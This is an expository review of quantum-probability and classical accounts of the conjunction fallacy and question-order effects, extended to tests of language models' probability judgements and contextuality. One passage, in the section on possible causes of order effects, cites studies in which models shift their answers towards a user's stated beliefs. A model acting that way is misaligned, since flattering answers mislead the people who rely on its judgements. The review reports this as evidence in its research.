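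Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2018) tested this kind of prediction in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*. Their participants read about Linda and then answered "is Linda a feminist?" and "is Linda a bank teller?" in one order or the other. In case the results were specific to Linda's story, they also used three others known to produce the fallacy, including one about a man from a health survey who might be over 55 and might have had a heart attack. They ran three experiments in France with 302 to 496 students each, some on paper and some on computers, with and without payment.

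Researchers tested for an order effect, the QQ equality and the Grand Reciprocity equations. The absence of an order effect or a violation of the QQ equality would be evidence against every version of the projective account, regardless of its number of dimensions. The results conflicted with the models' predictions, and the researchers concluded that this account of the fallacy fails.

A defender could answer that silently weighing two traits as part of one judgement differs from answering two questions aloud. The fallacy also usually appears when people rank or rate probabilities, and someone who rates a statement at 31% may well answer "no" every time when asked whether it is true. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues reply that supporters use the same model to explain the fallacy and question-order effects, and count that breadth as one of its main strengths. Treating the two effects separately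 would protect the explanation of Linda, but it would also remove the most direct independent check on the angles.

### Adding noise

No choice of angles or dimensions can produce double fallacies, in which people judge a conjunction more likely than both of its parts. To explain them, *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2024) proposes the quantum sequential sampler. This model combines quantum and ordinary (Bayesian) probability, and adds a sampling process that turns a person's internal probability into the number they report. The reported numbers vary, so a conjunction's reported probability can exceed those of both its parts even though its internal probability never does.

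Suppose a simpler kind of noise, in which reports scatter around the internal values with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the internal probability is 55% for the conjunction and 60% for its likelier part, the person will report a higher number for the conjunction than for that part about 36% of the time. With 31% and 75%, as in the Linda example, this will happen about 0.1% of the time.

Huang and colleagues compared their model with a leading Bayesian one in a new experiment, which produced one of the largest datasets on probability judgements so far. They argue that their model is more accurate, and they also found that people systematically overestimated probabilities. Huang and Busemeyer later compared the quantum sampler with two classical models with noise on the largest such dataset. People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, made up of puzzles with a tempting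 wrong answer, committed fewer fallacies. The quantum sampler captured this trend better than the classical models, though it also had limitations.

Adding noise also makes the model harder to refute. A single reliable double fallacy would rule out the model without noise, but the noisy version permits any individual answer, so researchers have to compare how often each kind of error occurs. Combining two kinds of probability also requires them to decide which pairs of events are incompatible. If they decide this after seeing the errors, it explains very little.

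Researchers could test in two ways whether simple noise explains double fallacies. If it does, the fallacies should be common when the conjunction and its likelier part have nearly the same internal probability, and should almost vanish as the gap widens. They should also become rarer when people make the same judgement several times and their ratings are averaged. If the averaged ratings still put a conjunction clearly above both of its parts, noise would not be the explanation, and the limit on projections would again be a problem for the theory.

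## Can classical accounts explain the same effects?

Noise is a classical idea, and some psychologists argue that ordinary probability can explain both the conjunction fallacy and question-order effects without quantum mathematics. Khrennikov, by contrast, states that classical probability allows no question-order effect. If a person already has fixed answers to questions A and B, then "yes to A and yes to B" is the same event as "yes to B and yes to A", so it must have the same probability in either order.

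That argument assumes asking a question leaves the respondent unchanged. In the Gallup poll, the two orders were separate experimental conditions, each with its own joint distribution of answers. Probability theory does not require those distributions to agree, just as it does not require a drug and a placebo to cure the same share of patients.

Tull and Ozawa find that order effects rule out only classical models in which answering never changes the respondent's state. Even simple deterministic models, in which each state fixes both the answer and the next state, can produce all the main effects Tull and Ozawa examine. They argue that to rule out all classical models, researchers would need data on joint decisions that violate a Bell inequality. A Bell inequality limits how strongly two separate answers can be related if both depend only on a shared classical state.

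For answers given in sequence, the challenge is to find a simple classical model that predicts the QQ equality instead of merely allowing it.

### Repeating the previous answer

Kang describes a model that does predict it. With probability r, the respondent repeats the answer they have just given. Otherwise they answer afresh, as if the question had come first. The rate of yes to B in second place is then

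$$p_{AB}(B_y)=r\,p(A_y)+(1-r)\,p(B_y)$$

Suppose r is 0.5, and that A gets a yes 80% of the time and B 40% of the time when each is asked first. Both get a yes 60% of the time when asked second.

| Answers | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Yes to A only | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Yes to B only | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| No to both | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Total disagreement | 0.28 | 0.28 |

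The order effects are large, but the QQ equality holds exactly. The two answers can differ only when the respondent answers the second question afresh, and in that case neither answer affects the other, so the order of the questions makes no difference. The equality also holds when some people repeat their first answer more often than others, provided the same mix of people receives each order.

This model avoids a problem of the two-dimensional quantum model, which requires the second answer to match the first equally often after a yes and after a no. In the repetition example, the answers to A and B match for 70% of those who say yes to A and 80% of those who say no to A.

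The equality does depend on people repeating "yes" and "no" equally often. Someone who likes to agree might repeat a yes with probability 0.6 and a no with probability only 0.2. With the same first-place rates, disagreement is then 0.256 when A comes first and 0.416 when B does, an imbalance of −0.16. In general,

$$\text{imbalance}=(r_{\text{no}}-r_{\text{yes}})\,[\,p(A_y)-p(B_y)\,]$$

### Does the repetition model fit the surveys?

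Repetition with a single r also predicts that when A comes first instead of second, the share saying yes to both rises by r times the difference between the two first-place rates (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 in the table). Kang reports that Wang and colleagues checked this in their survey data and found practically no relationship (a correlation of 0.04), so they rejected the model.

The model also can't reproduce all the results in David Moore's review of polls. It predicts that the two rates move towards each other by equal amounts, which fits the Clinton and Gore results fairly well. It can't make both rates rise, and for a single respondent it can't push them apart.

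In *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*, Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2018) describe a class of repeat-choice models that yield the QQ equality, or make it very likely, and account for the data about as well as the quantum model does. They also object to how Wang and colleagues pooled their respondents, arguing that treating everyone in a survey as alike can lead researchers to reject some of the classical models by mistake.

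An invented example shows how pooling different kinds of respondents can mislead. Half the respondents always answer afresh, saying yes to A with probability 0.9 and to B with probability 0.5. The other half repeat their first answer on the second question with probability 0.8, and their fresh answers are yes to A with probability 0.3 and to B with probability 0.5. Across the whole sample, 60% say yes to A when it comes first and 68% when it comes second, while the figures for B are 50% and 42%. The gap between A and B is wider in second position, as it was for Gingrich and Dole, even though everyone either repeats or answers afresh. In both orders, 30% of respondents give different answers to the two questions.

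A stronger tendency to repeat "yes" than "no" can raise the rate of "yes" answers to both questions when they are asked second. Suppose each question gets 50% "yes" when asked first, and people again repeat a "yes" with probability 0.6 and a "no" with probability 0.2. Both questions then get 60% "yes" when asked second. The QQ equality still holds because the two first-place rates are the same. When those rates differ a lot, the same tendency should break the equality. Researchers could test this with surveys in which both rates rose, if enough of those surveys had unequal first-place rates.

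These examples show what effects repetition can produce, but a model that needs a new mix of people for each poll explains less than one with fixed settings. The quantum model has the same weakness, since its overlap s must also be fitted to each poll.

### Priming as another classical route

Costello and Watts, in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, derive the equality from memory instead of repetition. In their model, people judge a statement by recalling a sample of relevant memories and counting how many support it. Answering B makes the memories that supported B more active, so they are more likely to turn up in the sample for A. The yes rate for A then changes in proportion to

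$$P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A)\,P(B)$$

This quantity is positive when A and B tend to be true together, and zero when they are unrelated. Costello and Watts showed that the model satisfies the QQ equality, then tested the model's predictions about the size of order effects on the surveys Wang and colleagues collected. The predicted and actual effects on question A correlated at 0.41 across all 72 datasets and at 0.71 across the 17 with the largest order effects.

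One reason to discount this success is that Costello and Watts measured the association between A and B partly from people's answers to A when it came after B, and calculated the order effect from those same answers. A chance surplus of yeses in that half of a sample would raise both numbers, so we should expect some correlation whichever theory is correct.

The formula is also the same for both questions, so the two rates should rise or fall together by equal amounts. That fits the polls in which both rates rose or both fell, but Clinton's rate rose when the question about him came second, while Gore's fell. Priming therefore can't explain the best-known example in the literature, which repetition explains well. The two processes could operate together, though a model that combined them would need its own test of the QQ equality.

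### Probability plus noise

For the conjunction fallacy, the main classical account has no role for order. In *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012), people estimate a probability by counting remembered episodes in which the event happened, but misread each episode with a small probability d. If the correct estimate is P, the average estimate is

$$(1-d)\,P+d\,(1-P)=(1-2d)\,P+d$$

Random errors therefore bias estimates toward 50%. With d = 0.1, an event that should be estimated at 5% gets 14% on average, and one that should be estimated at 95% gets 86%. When an event is rare, there are many more non-events to count by mistake than real events to miss.

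Suppose the correct figures for Linda are 5% for "bank teller" and 4% for "feminist bank teller". With noise, the average estimates become 14% and 13.2%. These are slightly closer together, and individual estimates scatter around them, so a person will often give the conjunction the higher number. But if the noise is the same for both statements, this can't happen more than half the time, whereas about 85% of Tversky and Kahneman's participants made the error.

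Costello and Watts therefore assume slightly more noise for conjunctions, on the statistical principle that errors in the parts accumulate in the whole. If d is 0.15 for the conjunction, its average rises to 17.8%, above the 14% for "bank teller". *First steps to a constructor theory of cognition* (2019) objects that nothing justifies assuming different amounts of noise in advance. The objection has some merit against the 2012 version, in which each remembered episode carries a single mark for the conjunction and people misread it as often as any other mark, so there is no second step in which an extra error could occur.

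The better evidence for the account is a pattern of errors that cancel. Each estimate contains one d, so in the first expression below the noise should disappear, and in the second one d should remain:

$$P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)=0$$

$$P(A\text{ and }B)+P(A\text{ and not }B)-P(A)=d$$

Probability theory requires both expressions to be zero. In the experiments that Costello and Watts review, people's estimates average close to zero on the first expression and clearly above it on the second. They argue that the quantum model predicts the wrong pattern, because it implies that if people consider A before B, the second expression should be exactly zero and the first should differ from zero by the size of an order effect. The quantum sequential sampler, which adds noise to the quantum model, might escape this criticism, but the noise would then be part of the explanation.

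People's errors in the 2020 election experiment look too large for this account. For four outcomes that cover every possibility, it predicts an average total of 1 + 2d, which stays below 200% because d can't exceed 0.5. People's totals missed 100% by an average of 125 points. To produce errors that large, the noise would have to be so strong that the estimates carried little information about the states.

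### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, derive the same averages from a sensible strategy. They imagine someone at a village fair who wonders about knocking a coconut off its stand, and who can recall or picture a single throw, which succeeded. Going by frequency alone, the person would conclude that success is certain. It is wiser to allow for other possibilities, and the standard Bayesian way to do this is to add a small number β of imaginary successes and the same number of imaginary failures. With S successes in N samples, the estimate is

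$$\hat P=\frac{S+\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

For β = 1, one successful throw gives estimates of 2/3 for hitting the coconut, 2/3 for hitting it and knocking it off, and 1/3 for hitting it without knocking it off. The last two should add up to the first, but they total 1. The person has accepted some inconsistency to get estimates that will usually be more accurate.

Averaged over many samples, the estimate for an event with probability P is

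$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,P+\frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

This is the noise formula with d = β/(N + 2β). With eight samples and β = 1, d is 0.1, which gives the same 14% and 13.2% for Linda. Using a smaller sample for the conjunction has the same effect as adding noise to it. Five samples instead of eight would raise its average to 17.1%. A smaller sample is plausible because a person with two specified traits may be harder to picture than a person with one.

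The fallacy can also occur when a more specific description makes examples easier to find. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people estimated that four pages of a novel would contain more seven-letter words ending in "ing" than seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in sixth place.

The noise account and the sampler predict the same average judgements, so researchers can't use the conjunction fallacy to distinguish them. Their predictions differ for conditional probabilities, and in two experiments Zhu and colleagues found that the sampler matched people's average judgements better. Which model better fit the spread of individual answers depended on how many samples the team assumed people drew.

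### Tests on language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models. They used 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England in 2025, and asked for the probability of each event and of various combinations. The models had to reply with only a number. Zhu and Griffiths then combined the answers into eight expressions that should all equal zero.

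The deviations followed the human pattern. They were small when an expression added as many terms as it subtracted, larger when it had one extra positive term, and larger still when it had two. Bigger models deviated less. When the researchers repeated each question five times, the answers varied most for events with intermediate probabilities, as people's do.

This pattern fits the Bayesian sampler, but it fits other accounts too. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a respondent who answered 0.5 to everything would produce the same kind of deviations, though the changing spread of answers shows that the models weren't doing that. The spread is also evidence against the 2012 noise model, in which repeated estimates vary equally for every event, but not against Costello and Watts's later version, in which people draw a random sample of memories each time. Zhu and Griffiths concede that their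 results can't separate noise from the sampler.

Zhu and Griffiths prefer the sampler because, under certain conditions, predicting the next word is mathematically equivalent to Bayesian inference about a hidden process that generated the text. One condition is exchangeability, which means that the order of the observations carries no information. They accept that this may not strictly hold for the pieces of text a model reads. Order effects are direct evidence that it often fails, so the equivalence is an unpromising way to explain them.

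Newer models give less reason to expect a general pull towards 50%. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on short sets of records, such as the inspection log of a faulty machine. In separate sessions, each model gave the probability of an event directly, the probability of each possible hidden cause, and the probability of the event given each cause. The direct answer should equal

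$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z)$$

where X is the event and z runs over the possible causes. GPT-6.1 Sol missed by an average of 1.5 percentage points and Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were much less consistent, and some of their errors persisted when Potash reworded the question. But most of the persistent error differed from item to item. Haiku's direct answers tended to be slightly too high for its other estimates, and Gemini's slightly too low.

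Potash did not set out to test the sampler, and errors that vary by item don't refute it. Checking whether the probabilities in the same study add up correctly is simpler and more informative. If the same rule pulls each estimate towards 50%, the probabilities of three competing causes should add up to 1 + d, or 110% with d = 0.1. Potash reports that the models' probabilities added up correctly almost everywhere. GPT-5's totals for four election outcomes were off by only 0.1 points, which also suggests almost no such pull, although its memory window may have helped.

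The difference from the 2024 results could be due to better models or to reasoning, which Zhu and Griffiths did not allow. Models that reasoned more were not reliably more consistent in Potash's data. The two most consistent models wrote about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less consistent ones wrote 4,400 to 7,200.

### Why order matters to a transformer

Memory and sampling may be poor descriptions of a language model, but order dependence doesn't require either. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, calculates the probability of each new token from all the text before it. The probability of a whole text is therefore

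$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the token in position t. This is ordinary classical probability. When question B follows question A, the model calculates its answer from A, its reply to A, and then B. When B comes first, the model calculates it from B alone. These are different inputs, and nothing in the formula makes their outputs agree.

In Tull and Ozawa's terms, the text so far is the respondent's state, and adding an answer changes it. A model's order effects are therefore classical by construction, even if their pattern matches a quantum formula.

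The model processes each token using earlier tokens but never later ones, so if question A comes before question B, A can affect how the model processes B, but not the reverse. A mechanism called attention determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. In many models, this depends on the distance between the two tokens as well as their content.

A model therefore has to learn order independence, and for some tasks models do. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models the results of up to six experiments on invented proteins and asked for the probability of each protein class. With reasoning on, recent open-weight models came very close to the exact Bayesian answer, which doesn't depend on the order of the results, but with reasoning off they were far from it. Questions about values have no comparable formula for the answer, so a model has less to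 calculate and the surrounding text has more room to influence it.

### Four possible causes

Changing the order of questions changes the model's input, which explains why an order effect is possible but not its direction. The simplest candidate explanation for the direction is copying, in which a token that has just appeared becomes more likely to appear again. In Sandhan and colleagues' experiment with altered replies, models continued a run of neutral answers, which supports this explanation.

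Copying has limits, however. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that repeat the same suggested answer many times. They prove that the effect of repetition levels off in an idealized transformer. In their experiments, some answers flipped almost at once, some only after many repetitions, and some never did. A repetition model with the same r for every question is therefore unlikely to describe a language model well. The rate would presumably be lower where the model already strongly favours an answer.

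A model may also keep its answers consistent with earlier ones, which can require a different word from the one it used before. For example, if it has put the chance of rain at 70%, it should put the chance of no rain at 30%. Filbry and colleagues provide good evidence of this. They asked three models for probabilities of related future events and checked whether a bettor could combine the answers into bets that guaranteed a profit against the model. Across separate conversations, this was possible in more than half the cases for almost every model and rule they tested. Within one conversation, it was possible in 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one of 30 for a Gemma model.

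Copying can't explain that improvement, because answers that were consistent with each other were often different numbers. But seeing the related questions together may have helped as much as seeing the earlier answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Kumaran and colleagues' work better isolates the effect of seeing an earlier answer, because it made Gemma stick to that answer only when the answer appeared to be its own.

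The evidence on position is less direct. Filbry and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave evidence more or less weight depending on where it appeared in the prompt, and the recency effect in the Polish criminal cases is consistent with models giving more weight to later text. But that experiment did not use filler text to separate the effect of distance from that of order. If the recency effect shrank when filler pushed the evidence further from the question, position would be a likely cause.

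Finally, a model may use the earlier question to work out what the asker wants. Someone who asks whether a hospital should admit a mistake, and then asks the same about a company, may seem to be checking for double standards. Models do respond to cues about the asker. Claude Mythos Preview did so when Anthropic's welfare team introduced itself, and Hu and colleagues cite several studies in which models moved their answers towards a user's stated beliefs. In those cases the asker gave the information directly, whereas here the model would have to infer it from the order of the questions.

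To test whether an order effect comes from the model guessing the asker's purpose, a researcher could tell the model that a computer had drawn both questions at random from a long list. An effect caused by such guessing should then shrink, while one caused by copying or position should stay about the same.

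## Which account fits language models better?

A language model's order effects are classical by construction, but a quantum formula could still describe them better. It would have to predict the model's answers more accurately than classical formulas do, or with fewer adjustable parameters. The most direct test so far is a pilot study by Kang, which checks the QQ equality on one small model. Its results favour neither account.

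### Eighteen pairs of questions

Kang tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, on 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from old opinion surveys, three were survey pairs with the names changed, and five were new. He asked each pair in both orders, filling in each possible answer to the first question and reading the next-token probabilities as described earlier. On the 13 pairs taken or adapted from surveys, the model answered with a letter. Kang ran those pairs twice, swapping what the letters meant, and averaged the results.

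The quantity of interest is the imbalance

$$q=\text{disagreement when A comes first}-\text{disagreement when B comes first}$$

where disagreement is the probability that the two answers differ. The QQ equality requires q to be zero, and Kang accepted anything within 0.02 of zero. By that standard the equality held on 5 pairs and failed on 13. The table shows five of the 18. Each change is the rate of "yes" in second place minus the rate in first place.

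| Pair | Change in yes to A | Change in yes to B | Imbalance | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-06 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | Holds |
| s1-07 | −0.39 | +0.39 | 0.00 | Holds |
| s1-05 | 0.00 | −0.73 | −0.73 | Fails |
| s1-11 | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.05 | Fails |
| s3-08 | +0.38 | +0.99 | −0.61 | Fails |

The projective model and the simple repetition model, in which a respondent repeats "yes" and "no" equally often, both predict an imbalance of zero on every pair. The 13 failures therefore count against both. The five passes only weakly support either model, because three of those pairs had almost no order effect and so satisfied the equality automatically. Simple repetition also predicts that the two rates shift by equal amounts in opposite directions, but they did not in pairs s1-11 and s3-08.

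### What saturation does to the test

The failures are hard to interpret without the probabilities behind them. Kang counted a pair as saturated if more than half of its readings put over 99% of the probability on one answer. By that rule, 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated, and all 18 were at a 95% threshold.

If a respondent's answers are completely certain and reversing the questions flips one of the two, the pair changes from agreeing to disagreeing or vice versa, and the imbalance is 1 or −1. If reversing them flips both answers or neither, the imbalance is 0. Whether the equality holds then depends only on whether the number of flipped answers is odd or even, which has little to do with how a theory combines probabilities.

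The flips also depended on the letter labels. On 4 of the 13 pairs with letter labels, the equality held under one labelling and failed under the other. (These 13 are not the 13 pairs that failed overall.) On a pair from a 1997 survey, the imbalance was −0.56 with one labelling and +0.92 with the other, so the average of +0.18 is far from both results.

Kang tried to get more varied answers by telling the model to respond as a survey participant in the year of the original poll. Seven of the eight pairs for which he could do this stayed saturated. The instruction did change the answers, though, moving the imbalance on s1-06 from −0.01 to −1.00, the most extreme value possible.

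None of this seems to be a technical fault. The model gave almost no probability to anything except the permitted answers, and in spot checks its sampled replies matched the probabilities. Kang suggests several possible causes of saturation, including training to follow instructions, the letter labels, and strong preferences on these questions. He did not vary them, so the pilot can't show which is responsible. It also can't show whether larger models would behave the same way.

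### A pair with large order effects and no imbalance

Pair s1-07 looks at first like a small version of the Clinton–Gore poll, with large shifts in both rates and no change in disagreement.

| Answers | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.387 | 0.000 |
| Yes to A only | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Yes to B only | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| No to both | 0.613 | 1.000 |
| Total disagreement | 0.000 | 0.000 |

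The model's second answer matched its first in both question orders. It said yes to both questions 38.7% of the time when A came first, and never said yes to either when B came first.

Kang points out that passing the equality doesn't prove that a projective model can reproduce the whole table. A calculation from his figures shows that none can, regardless of its number of dimensions. In a projective model, disagreement equals $p(A_y)+p(B_y)-2s$, where $p(A_y)$ and $p(B_y)$ are the "yes" rates when each question is asked first, and $s$ measures the overlap between the two "yes" projections. B never gets a "yes" when asked first, so the state has no projection onto "yes to B" and $s$ must be zero. Disagreement should then be 0.387 in both orders, but it was zero in both.

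A single repetition rate can't fit both pairs. A respondent who always repeats the previous answer would produce exactly this table, but would never give two different answers on any pair. On s1-05, the model's two answers must have differed at least 73% of the time in one order.

The result on s1-07 also comes mostly from one labelling. Kang's separate figures imply that, when A came first, the model said yes to both questions about 68% of the time under one labelling and about 9% under the other. Each letter kept its meaning throughout a conversation, so the table doesn't show whether the model copied a letter or agreed with its earlier view.

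The pair s1-07 counts against the projective model, while other pairs count against simple repetition. Nearly every pair is saturated and many results depend on the labels, so it would be unwise to generalize either result to language models as a whole.

### How much imbalance can shifting rates explain?

When the equality fails, researchers can ask whether the failure is larger than the order effects themselves would allow. Contextuality-by-Default, a method developed by Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala, gives a limit. For two yes/no questions asked in both orders, Kang writes it as

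$$|q|\;\le\;|\text{change in yes to }A|+|\text{change in yes to }B|$$

If the imbalance is above this limit, the answers are "contextual" in the method's technical sense.

The Clinton–Gore poll shows where the limit comes from. Suppose 100 people each have a fixed answer to each question in each position. Clinton's rate rose by 7 points when he came second, so at least seven people must answer differently about him depending on position. At least eight must do so about Gore. If nobody else changes, at most 15 people can move between agreeing and disagreeing, so disagreement can change by up to 15 points. The actual rates of disagreement were 22.1% and 22.5%, an imbalance of about 0.4 points, compared with the limit of 15.

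If disagreement had changed by 20 points, more than 15 people must have changed an answer. Some of their changes would have been in opposite directions and cancelled out in the overall rates. A change larger than the limit is a sign of these offsetting changes.

Of Kang's 18 pairs, 16 were within the limit and two were too close to call. A saturated model could hardly have given any other result, because a fully deterministic respondent can reach the limit but never exceed it. If one of its answers flips, the imbalance and the summed shift are both 1. If both flip, the imbalance is 0 and the summed shift is 2. These results are therefore weak evidence about models whose answers vary more.

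### Pronouns that refer to someone else

In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) found many cases above the limit. They tested five open-weight models on pairs of sentences about two people. In the first sentence of one pair, a technician told a customer "she had finished the repair". In the second, the technician told the customer "BLANK could pay in cash", and the model had to fill the blank with "he" or "she". The first pronoun refers to the technician and the blank to the customer, so the first sentence gives no information about the customer's gender.

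The first pronoun nevertheless had a strong effect, usually making the model more likely to choose the same gender again. Without the extra sentence, four of the five models made choices that matched common gender stereotypes to some degree. Adding it mostly removed that match. Two unrelated opening sentences, such as "The sky is blue", generally had less effect.

To apply Contextuality-by-Default, the researchers treated the two sentences as two questions and presented them in both orders. The share of the 180 sentence pairs that exceeded the limit in at least one order of the options ranged from 19% for a Qwen model to 52% for Phi-4. Option order strongly affected the results. For GPT-OSS-20B, more than a quarter of pairs exceeded the limit when the masculine pronoun was listed first, but only 3% did when the feminine pronoun was first.

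The difference from Kang's result may reflect how much the answers varied. Before any context, GPT-OSS-20B's choices were spread around 50–50, which makes an excess possible. More pairs exceeded the limit when Kumar and colleagues made the model's sampling more random. Kang also mentions differences in the task and in how the two studies calculate their probabilities, and cites Tuan's audit of business agents, which also found no excess.

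There are reasons to treat the 19–52% cautiously. The researchers chose the first pronoun themselves, but the test depends on how the model's own two answers are related. In the appendix, they also calculate the joint term by multiplying two separate averages. With that formula, no pair could exceed the limit, because the product of two numbers between −1 and 1 can't change by more than the sum of the changes in the two numbers. The reported percentages must therefore come from another calculation, which the paper doesn't explain.

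The models may also have misread the sentences. When the researchers asked which of the two people the blank referred to, accuracy ranged from 45% to 74%, and guessing would give about 50%. If a model interprets both pronouns as referring to the technician, repeating the first one is reasonable.

### Does an excess point to quantum structure?

The projective model, the best-known quantum account of question order, predicts an imbalance of exactly zero, so an excess is evidence against it. If the percentages Kumar and colleagues report are right, the model fails on all those sentence pairs.

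Some classical models can easily produce an excess. Suppose each question gets a yes half the time, whether it comes first or second. The respondent repeats the previous answer with probability 0.6 when A comes first and 0.2 when B comes first, and otherwise answers independently. The two answers then disagree 20% of the time when A comes first and 40% when B does, although the yes rate for each question is the same in both orders. With pronouns, this could happen if a model linked the two people more closely in one order of the sentences than in the other.

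| Account | Imbalance | Can it exceed the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Projective model | 0 | No |
| Repetition at one rate | 0 | No |
| Repetition at different rates for yes and no | $(r_{\text{no}}-r_{\text{yes}})\,[p(A_y)-p(B_y)]$ | No |
| Repetition at different rates in the two orders | $(r_{BA}-r_{AB})\,S$ | Yes |
| Unrestricted quantum instruments | Any value | Yes |

In the fourth row, S is the probability that two independent first-place answers would disagree. The formulas for repetition are Kang's. The entry in the third row is "No" because the summed shifts in that model are always at least $(r_{\text{yes}}+r_{\text{no}})\,|p(A_y)-p(B_y)|$, which is never smaller than the imbalance.

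Kumar and colleagues are therefore right that a uniform habit of repeating the last pronoun could not explain an excess. They conclude that a model's bias often forms anew in each context instead of being a stable quantity that context shifts. That may be true, but it is a claim about how much context matters and doesn't require quantum probability.

### Bell-type tests with animal sounds

Other studies look for quantum structure in how models combine words. In *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT and Gemini a test they had given to 81 people in 2011. The respondent picks the best example of "The Animal Acts" from four sentences, each combining an animal with a sound. The animals are either horse and bear (question A) or tiger and cat (A′), and the sounds are either growls and whinnies (B) or snorts and meows (B′).

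Horse, tiger, growls and snorts count as +1, and the alternatives count as −1. Each choice scores the product of its two values, and E is the average score for one combination of questions. The researchers calculate

$$\text{CHSH}=E(A',B')+E(A',B)+E(A,B')-E(A,B)$$

If a respondent had one fixed answer to each of the four questions, this would equal $a'(b'+b)+a(b'-b)$. Since b and b′ are each 1 or −1, one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The total therefore can't be above 2, even after averaging over many respondents. This limit is a Bell inequality, and separate measurements on entangled particles can exceed it, reaching about 2.83.

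| Respondent | CHSH |
|---|---|
| 81 people | 2.42 |
| ChatGPT, told to be imaginative | 2.25 |
| ChatGPT, neutral instructions | 3.09 |
| Gemini, told to be imaginative | 2.12 |
| Gemini, neutral instructions | 4 |
| Either model, in a guided conversation | 4 |

Aerts and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge has a quantum structure. But a respondent who knows what noises animals make will score 4 without any such structure. The natural choices are "the horse whinnies", "the horse snorts", "the tiger growls" and "the cat meows", which score −1, 1, 1 and 1. The first score is subtracted from the sum of the other three, and the total reaches 4 because the choice of animal depends on which sounds are available. With neutral instructions, ChatGPT chose the tiger over the cat 78% of the time when the sounds were growls and whinnies, and 4% of the time when they were snorts and meows.

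The Bell inequality assumes that such shifts don't happen. Contextuality-by-Default allows for them by raising the limit from 2 to 2 plus twice the sum of the shifts in the four rates. For ChatGPT with neutral instructions, the limit becomes at least 6.5, and no set of answers can score above 4. One cell in the published table doesn't match the reported score of 3.09, and correcting it would raise the limit further. The 81 people's answers are also well within their adjusted limit of about 5.8.

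Aerts and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that the ban on such shifts applies in physics, where it rules out signals between distant particles. In language, they find it more interesting that words behave differently in combination than alone, and that no single classical probability distribution covers all four questions. The last point is correct, but the shift from 78% to 4% already establishes it. A classical model can use a different distribution for each question, just as it can for each question order.

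The answers also weren't independent. In the guided conversation, the researchers discussed each choice with ChatGPT and told it that they too liked "the tiger growls" before asking the last question. In the other tests, they had the model make all four choices ten or eleven times in each reply. They told it to disregard its previous answers, but those were still in its context and could influence later ones. The 81 sets of answers for each condition came from only eight replies, so they are much weaker evidence than answers from 81 people.

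The same paper reports that word frequencies in stories by the two models follow a formula for quantum particles called bosons. In a Winnie-the-Pooh story by Gemini, "a" appeared 132 times. The boson formula predicted 185, while a formula for classical particles predicted 23. This shows that a few words are much more common than an exponential curve allows. But a handful of words were already known to make up much of any text, and many non-quantum processes could produce this pattern.

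*The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* (Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues, 2026) also describes clear violations of a Bell inequality in language models. *Emergent Non-Classical Probabilistic Structure in Large Language Models Under Contextual Modulations* similarly claims that models' probabilities in different contexts don't fit a single classical probability space, and adds that this doesn't imply quantum physics inside the network. It is unsurprising that they don't fit a single space, because each context is a different input to the network.

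### Fifty-two million sets of sentences in BERT

Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, ran a far larger test on BERT, an older model that predicts missing words. They built sentences like these:

- There is an apple and a strawberry. The ___ is red and the same one is round.
- There is an apple and a strawberry. The ___ is round and the same one is sweet.
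- There is an apple and a strawberry. The ___ is sweet and the other one is red.

The sentences can't all describe the same two fruits, because the first two imply that the red fruit is the sweet one and the third contradicts this. Lo and colleagues made 51,966,480 such sets from nouns and adjectives in the Simple English Wikipedia and had BERT fill each gap with one of the two nouns. Of these sets, 71.1% were contextual under Contextuality-by-Default, and 0.148% were contextual under a stricter test that tolerates much less shifting.

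The contradiction comes from the wording, though, and not from BERT. The words "the same one" and "the other one" fix how the two descriptions in each sentence go together, and the researchers built those links into their tables. BERT contributed only the probability of each noun. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be its probabilities for "apple" in the three sentences. The set then counts as contextual when the shifts add up to less than 1:

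$$|p_1-p_2|+|p_2-p_3|+|p_1+p_3-1|<1$$

If BERT favors neither word in any of the three sentences, the sum is 0 and the set is clearly contextual. If BERT gives "apple" a probability of 0.995 in all three, the sum is 0.99 and the set still counts as contextual, though at exactly 1 it would not. Lo and colleagues found that a great many sets lie at this boundary, and they suggest that BERT often predicts the same word with high probability in all three sentences. This saturation, which made an excess impossible in Kang's test, puts many sets near the boundary here, so the 71.1% depends partly on tiny differences in probability.

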